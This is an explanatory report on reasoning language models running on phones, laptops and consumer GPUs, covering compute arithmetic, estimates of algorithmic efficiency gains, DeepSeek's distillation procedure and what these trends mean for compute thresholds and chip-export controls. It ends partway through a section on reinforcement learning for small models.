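# Reasoning models on small, low-cost hardware, and what efficiency gains mean for compute governance

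## Reasoning models, small hardware and the argument about compute

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, the first to reach a wide public, ran only in data centres when it appeared in September 2024. Smaller reasoning models now run on laptops. This matters for government AI rules and forecasts of the AI industry's chip purchases, both of which are based on computing power.

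A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text from all the tokens before it. A token is about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each prediction is a long calculation using the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Small models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion.

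Researchers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on producing a model. Inference compute is the FLOP spent on running the finished model to answer requests. Two rules of thumb give the rough size of each. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Take a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens:

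- Training: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.
- One answer of 10,000 tokens: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁴ = 6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

The developer pays for training once, but someone pays for inference with every request. It would take 3 billion long reasoning answers to match the cost of the training run. A direct answer of 300 tokens would cost about a thirtieth as much as a long one, so reasoning at length changes the economics of running a model.

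### More computing for each answer

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by using more compute for training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed a second way. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model learned to write a long reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer, in which it broke problems into steps, corrected mistakes and switched approach when one failed. Its accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose both with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. OpenAI plotted both results with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute rather than adding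 a fixed amount.

A model can use more compute on an answer in two ways. It can write one longer trace, where later steps build on earlier ones. This takes time because the model must generate the tokens one after another. Or it can write several traces independently, and a program can pick the answer that most of them reach. Those traces can run in parallel, but the model can't use mistakes in one to improve another, and voting only helps if the right answer is also the most common one.

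OpenAI reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single trace per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 traces, which took about 64 times the computing. Generating 1,000 traces and ranking them with a separate scoring program, which can find a correct answer even when few traces reach it, gave 93%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, the 64-way vote raised the score only from 9% to 13%. Voting also did little for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, where the score rose from 77.3% to 78.0%. Repeated attempts seem to help most when the model is already right fairly often and its wrong answers vary.

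In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Ord (2025) drew on earlier research to estimate that ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance about as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Ord also noted that a developer can match inference compute to the task, using perhaps 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every request.

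The change also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two trends mostly cover different years (the last record in the non-reasoning group dates from February 2025), so the gap between them does not isolate the contribution of reasoning.

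### Total and active parameters

The computation needed to generate a long trace depends on how much of the model is used for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which developers divide large parts of the model into blocks, called experts, and add a small router that selects a few of them for each token. A model's total parameters are all the numbers stored in it, and its active parameters are those used for any one token.

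Model names often give both the total and active parameter counts. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, one of the models on Epoch AI's list, has 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. Processing a token therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model of 3 billion parameters, though the model has the storage capacity of a much larger one. This design doesn't reduce memory needs in the same way, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so a device normally has to keep all 35 billion parameters in memory it can access quickly.

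### The tiers of small hardware

Small hardware here means phones, laptops, embedded boards (compact computers built into robots, cameras and other machines) and single gaming graphics cards. Language models on these devices are limited mainly by memory, which determines how large a model the device can hold, and by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from memory. Bandwidth limits how fast the model generates text because the chip has to read the active parameters again for each token.

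| Tier | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 100 GB/s (leaked figure) | a few watts | from $1,199 |
| Laptop | MacBook Air, M5 chip | 16 GB, up to 32 GB | 153 GB/s | 40 W adapter | from $1,299 |
| Embedded board | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | up to 25 W | $399 |
| Gaming card | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | 575 W | from $6,599 |
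| Data-centre chip | Nvidia B200 | about 180 GB | about 8,000 GB/s | about 1,000 W | tens of thousands of dollars |

The phone figures are the least certain. Apple (2026) announced 50% more memory bandwidth than in the previous model but gave no absolute number. The figure of roughly 100 GB/s comes from a pre-launch leak reported by the technology site KOCPC. According to Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine*, the announced increase is consistent with leaks about a wider connection to memory. The 12 GB memory figure comes from 91mobiles' listing, *Apple iPhone 18 Pro 2TB Specifications*. Apple's *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)* lists the laptop's memory, bandwidth and adapter, and the embedded board's bandwidth figure comes from its maker, NVIDIA.

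Each tier covers a wide range of hardware. The most expensive MacBook Pro chip supports up to 128 GB of memory at 614 GB/s, according to iClarified's *Apple Introduces MacBook Pro With M5 Pro and M5 Max* (2026). That is four times the memory of the RTX 5090 with about a third of the bandwidth. At the low end of the gaming tier, the RTX 5050 has 8 GB. The data-centre chip in the table has about 15 times the memory of the phone and 80 times its bandwidth, and operators link many such chips to serve one large model.

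"Low-cost" also became a less accurate description of this hardware during 2026. Apple raised the price of the MacBook Air from $1,099 to $1,299 in June and blamed AI-driven demand for memory and storage, according to CBS News' *Apple and Microsoft announce price hikes amid soaring chip costs* (2026). The Jetson board went from $249 to $399, although JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) notes that the original version launched at $499. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months and that the cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States cost $420. In mid-November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found the RTX 5090 selling for more than three times its list price.

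### Three senses of "runs on this device"

People who report that a reasoning model runs on a phone or a laptop can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the model fits in memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the 35 billion parameters of the Qwen model take 70 GB. Quantization, which means storing parameters with fewer bits each, reduces this to 17.5 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a MacBook Air with 32 GB but not on a phone with 12 GB. The device also needs room for its other programs and for the KV cache, the working memory a model keeps for the text so far, which grows with every token of a reasoning trace. Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, sorts models by size on roughly the 2-byte basis: those under 1 billion parameters need up to about 2 GB and suit phones, those of 1 to 10 billion need 2 to 20 GB and suit high-end mobile devices or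 single graphics cards, and larger ones typically belong on servers. With quantization, each kind of device can hold models with more parameters than these ranges suggest.

A stricter meaning is that the model answers at a usable speed. Ten tokens per second is faster than most people read, and is fine for a direct answer of 300 tokens, which takes half a minute. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens takes nearly 17 minutes at that rate, or 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. What counts as usable depends on the purpose, since a voice assistant has to reply almost at once while a program that checks documents overnight does not.

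In its strongest sense, the claim that frontier reasoning runs on a laptop means that the model on the device is as capable as the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Epoch AI scored Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, at 145 on its index, about level with the full version of o1 from December 2024, which scored 143. The highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's list when the Qwen model came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, had 159. So the claim can be true of an earlier year's frontier without being true of the current one.

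### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the computing power it uses. Computing power suits this purpose because it is physical and countable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, few companies can make them, and a developer can estimate the FLOP that a training run will use. Governments rely mainly on compute thresholds and chip controls. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Chip controls, chiefly export rules, restrict who can buy the most advanced hardware. As Ord explains, thresholds let regulators single out the few most capable systems and leave the great majority of models alone, which works as long as training compute is a fair proxy for ability.

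### The argument from efficiency

The argument that efficiency gains undercut both this kind of governance and the market for chips has three premises and two conclusions.

- Premise 1: better methods, rather than more computing power, drive AI progress. Methods here include the design of models, the way developers train them and the choice of training data.
- Premise 2: developers can put reasoning ability into small models. The main technique is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.
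- Premise 3: those small models run on phones, laptops and other cheap machines.
- Conclusion 1: rules based on computing power will lose their hold.
- Conclusion 2: forecasts of chip demand are too high.

The argument for the first conclusion has two parts, one for each instrument. If developers can reach a given ability with less and less training compute, models with that ability will start to appear below any fixed threshold. And if those models run on ordinary consumer devices, a country or group that cannot buy data-centre chips can still use them. The second conclusion applies the same premises to spending. Better methods would make training runs smaller, and data centres would no longer have to serve the requests that phones and laptops handle themselves.

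Parts of this reasoning appear separately in the literature. Reddi gives further reasons for moving AI onto devices: faster responses, operation without a network connection and keeping personal data private. Reddi adds that the move could reduce the energy use and cost of centralised cloud infrastructure. Ord reaches something close to the first conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point, arguing that the growing use of compute after training weakens thresholds. On Ord's account, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, with 10,000 times more inference compute, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord still does not recommend abandoning thresholds, since the most capable models are likely to remain those that use a great deal of compute.

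The two conclusions also depend on different versions of the third premise. For chip demand to fall, local models have to be fast and good enough that people stop sending their requests to a data centre. For many everyday tasks, a model well short of the frontier may be good enough. Speed matters much less for whether a safety rule fails, because someone who wants a single dangerous answer can leave a laptop running all night. The model only has to be capable of producing that answer.

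## Whether better methods or more computing power drive AI progress

Developers have improved their methods and increased their computing power at the same time, so a higher test score doesn't show which of the two produced it. To compare them, researchers express better methods as savings in training compute. For two methods that reach the same score,

efficiency gain = training compute needed with the old method ÷ training compute needed with the new one.

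"Method" includes the training data here, as in premise 1. Effective compute combines the gain with what the developer spends:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Suppose last year's methods need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and this year's need 2.5 × 10²³, a fourfold efficiency gain. A developer who uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount last year's methods would have needed to do as well. That is 12 times the effective compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run last year, with a factor of 4 from better methods and 3 from more compute. Because the factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the credit. Methods account for log 4 ÷ log 12, or 56%, of the gain, and compute accounts for 44%.

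The claim that better methods drive AI progress can mean that they raise the best score any model has reached, or that they lower the compute needed to match a score already reached. With the fourfold gain in the example, a developer could train a better model with the same compute or an equally good one with a quarter of it. Some methods only lower the compute needed. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to reproduce but doesn't by itself take a developer past the best existing model.

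### What the best scores owe to compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

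Log-odds stretch the percentage scale near its ends, where each extra point is harder to gain. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2. The terms mean the following:

- Training compute follows the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Ten times more of it adds 0.79, which would lift a model from 50% to 69%.
- The period term captures methods that spread across the whole field. It measures how much better models with the same compute did in the later two of three periods.
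- The developer term captures what one company does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- The remainder is whatever is particular to one model, such as specialised training for certain tasks.

The efficiency gain for a term is 10^(term/0.789). The term for the last period is 0.692, which gives a gain of 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. This figure is hard to convert to a yearly rate because the estimate had already reached 7.8 in the middle period, with no further shared gain afterward. Efficiency varied more between developers than over time. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently.

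To find out what raised the best score, the researchers compared the top models in their first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. They also compared the first model to pass a low fixed score with the smallest model that later passed it.

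| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best score: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Fixed score: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this estimate, compute alone would have raised the best score by more than it actually rose. The figure is −1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its size and developer.

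The 80 to 90% figure has several limitations. The data end in March 2025 and come mainly from one test, although compute's share was only slightly lower, at 73 to 75%, on a set of hard mathematics problems. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for inference compute. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The compute formula counts only a model's own parameters and training tokens, so it omits compute used for reinforcement learning and for any teacher model. The parameter and token counts for large closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, but the overall pattern held when the researchers dropped the models with such estimates.

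The choice of starting model may matter more than any of these. Llama 2 70B ranked highest in the data for the first period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, some months earlier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models, or roughly tenfold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, that growth would add about 0.8, close to the 0.7 from shared methods. The 5,000-fold figure describes a jump from a mid-sized open-weight model to one of the largest models of its time. Starting from GPT-4 would probably give methods a bigger share.

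In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI progress comes from better methods rather than more training compute. They applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different unit, to 1,324 scores from 38 tests. To isolate the effect of compute, they measured how steeply ability rises with it within three families of Llama models, since models in a family share the same methods but differ in size. They then subtracted this effect from progress at the frontier. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 came from better methods. That is a little more than half, but the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

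The forecaster Eli also estimated 55% in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, based on efficiency improving 6.3-fold a year and compute growing 4.5-fold. This only weakly confirms the figure because the estimate draws partly on Epoch AI's work.

### Methods that pay off more at larger scale

Splitting the credit for AI progress between methods and compute is straightforward only if a method gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that the gain from the most important method varies with scale.

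The study began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. These used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the changes tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Measured against an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements that could not be tested, the total stayed under 100-fold. An earlier statistical study, which Ho led in 2024, had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

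To find the missing part, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tracked how fast their errors fell as compute grew. "Error" here means the error in predicting the next token, above a floor that no model can beat. With training compute C, it fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows how the Transformer's advantage depends on scale:

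efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at one error level to 29 at a lower one.

The other important change was in how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into parameters. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's group tested but diverge at larger scales, so following the old rule wastes more compute as runs get larger.

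Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gives a 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, with the two large changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

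As Ho points out in the Epoch AI review, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude without data. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning at each size. However, the same two changes dominated in every variation the researchers tried, so the finding that gains depend on scale is more reliable than the total.

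It also complicates measuring yearly progress in methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only builds larger ones. Measured against LSTMs, its methods seem to improve every year, although nobody has invented anything since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to dense Transformers, because they assume that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones.

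That constant may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both it grows with compute. The estimates differ on its size, but they suggest that another major method works best for developers with large budgets.

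Developers needed large training runs to get most of the benefit from the Transformer. If most of the gain in AI comes from methods like this, it makes little sense to credit the progress to methods rather than compute.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which some researchers think matters most. Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho summarises for Epoch AI, attributes most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress to better data. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now filter and rewrite text heavily, and they generate or buy material for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

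Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on different combinations of recipe and text, using one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the models were scored on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain, and switching recipes between the same years gave a 3.7-fold gain. These gains multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and text together improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two gains seem to overlap a good deal.

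Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that experiments with small models can't detect. Results from small models may also overstate the value of clean data, because these models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought cites a supporting study, in which filtering data helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute.

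Dividing AI progress among its causes still involves a lot of guesswork. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project trained a model for $73 that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but nobody has measured them separately.

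Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent methods both matter and that neither fully accounts for the numbers. Models kept improving over the year before the review although training compute grew little, which favours data because it is hard to explain with methods that need ever larger runs. Millidge's view supports Premise 1, because that premise counts data among the methods. The view also means that the gain depends on a supply of good text and expert work, and a developer with a clever design may have neither.

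### What reasoning training changes

Most of these measurements leave reasoning models out or stop before they appeared, but the estimates that include them suggest a large gain. An analysis by Ho and Arden Berg in August 2025 found that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as being as big as the Transformer's, at least on some tests. It also lists an analysis of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. GPT-5 is the best single example for premise 1 because it is a frontier model that took less training compute than its predecessor.

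But the saving applies only to training, and some of the computation moved from the developer's training run to the long reasoning traces the model generates when it answers questions. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

Reasoning training itself now uses a lot of compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the best reasoning models require millions of GPU-hours, each equal to one data-centre chip working for an hour. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity. Some of the rapid progress in that period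 therefore came from scaling up a stage of training that had started small.

Early evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning works better on models already trained with more compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models pre-trained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning and were stronger after the same amount of it. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to give to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The researchers found the same link between longer pre-training and faster improvement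 when they trained a language model of 1 billion parameters on mathematics.

These models are small, and chess puzzles are much narrower than the problems people give to reasoning models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. There is also no reliable estimate of yearly progress in this kind of training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

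Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about the best score. Estimates of methods' contribution range from under a fifth to somewhat more than half, and the low estimate depends on a questionable starting point. Even at the high estimate, compute accounts for much of the progress. The Transformer mostly benefited developers who trained large models, and reasoning gave developers a new way to use compute to make models more capable. A developer with good methods and little compute would have fallen behind the frontier.

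### The compute needed for a fixed score

Premise 1 is better supported as a claim about the training compute needed for an ability that already exists. Mertens and colleagues compared the training compute needed to reach a fixed score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. It fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, with shared methods and the developers' own techniques contributing about equally. When small developers were included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

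The 50-fold figure depends on which compute is counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the later model in the comparison, by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version with the larger one as its teacher. The compute formula leaves out the compute Nvidia had used to train that larger model. The formula is a fair measure for someone who can download a suitable teacher, but it understates the compute used in the whole process.

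Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, though both used the same amount of training compute. That works out to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error margins. Some researchers pick a level of ability, find the AI models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a line through them, often with only a few models. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once, so their estimates depend on its assumptions.

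Parker Whitfill has challenged one of those assumptions, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate counts some of the methods' effect as an effect of compute and understates progress in methods. If developers with less efficient methods compensate by using more compute, the estimate overstates that progress. Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's 2024 study estimated, and Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

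The highest estimates come from work on catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match an earlier result with less compute. The main example is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates how fast the compute needed to reach each of a series of ability levels fell. The median estimate is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

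Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that a result is possible and can train on the outputs of more advanced models. MIRI's analysis keeps distilled models in the data for this reason, whereas Ho, Denain and colleagues removed them. But the individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the tests. Reasoning also complicates the comparison, because the newer Qwen model in the example writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run through the tests than the larger model it beat.

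| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly efficiency gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× | about 1.8× to 2.6× (from the test of the exponents) |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× |
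| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around a forecast of 20× |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects how precisely they measured their own small models, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger. The rates are mostly higher in estimates that count more kinds of improvement. Including post-training, allowing models to copy from better ones, and selecting the most efficient model at each date all raise the estimate. Inference at a fixed score is also getting cheaper, with better methods contributing about a 3-fold gain a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

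The differences between these rates have large practical effects. If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a developer could reproduce it with 10²³ FLOP in two years at 10-fold a year, a little over four years at 3-fold, and about ten years at 1.57-fold. For recent models, a rate of several-fold a year seems most reasonable, because the lowest estimates leave out post-training and distillation, which developers of small models use heavily. Premise 1 is therefore right about the direction of change in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, though no one can yet give the rate with much confidence.

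Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency gains matter most for small models below the frontier, while Gundlach and colleagues find that they are greatest for the largest training runs. The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same text, so their result applies to model design and how developers scale models. Mertens and colleagues compared finished products, whose developers could also choose better data and use larger models to help train smaller ones. Better data and help from larger models probably account for much of the recent improvement in small models, but that help is available only after someone has paid to train a large model.

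## How reasoning ability is put into small models

Developers usually give small models reasoning ability through distillation. They train the small model, or "student", on a larger "teacher" model's reasoning traces as well as its answers. They also apply reinforcement learning to small models, though this has worked best on students that had already learned from a teacher.

### How a student learns from traces

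In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, about level with the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers collected problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming.
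2. A version of R1 wrote several traces for each problem.
3. The researchers kept only the traces that reached the right answer. A program checked many of them by comparing a result with the known one or running code against tests. For others, a second DeepSeek model compared the answer with a reference solution. The researchers also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.
4. They trained each student to reproduce the remaining traces.

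In the last step, the student predicts each token of a trace from the problem and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this sum over all the tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | problem, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. The training works the same way as pre-training, but on the teacher's traces instead of ordinary text. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the student gets a correction at every token, so it can learn a lot from each example. But the filter checks only final answers, so a trace with a faulty step can stay in the data if its final answer is right.

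DeepSeek ended up with about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all of them mathematics and code, and added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. Each student went through the whole set two or three times. The rules of thumb for compute give a rough idea of the work involved:

- Writing 4 billion tokens of reasoning: 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the discarded traces.
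- Training a student of 1.5 billion parameters on all 4.3 billion tokens three times: 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

For the smallest student model, generating the training examples took more computing than training on them. Neither step was expensive. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000, to create the data.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

The students were existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The table compares them with their teacher and with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. MATH-500 contains 500 math problems, most easier than those on the AIME, and LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems.

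| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
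| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, and at 4 bits per parameter it would take up less than 1 GB. It did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and contest programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 14-billion-parameter student came fairly close to the teacher's scores in mathematics, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored only three points higher than the 14-billion one on the AIME.

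A small student can also score higher by using more inference compute. When DeepSeek took a vote among 64 traces, the 7B student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score with a single trace. The small model needs far less memory than R1, but if the traces are equally long, the vote takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as one R1 trace, because 64 × 7 billion parameters is about 12 times R1's 37 billion active parameters.

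### Reinforcement learning on small models

DeepSeek also tried to do without the teacher, by giving a smaller model the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1. In this method, the model writes 16 traces for each question. Each trace earns a reward, mainly for a correct answer, and the training program compares that reward with those of the other traces:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

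A positive advantage makes the tokens in a trace more likely, and a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 traces are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right trace has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question.

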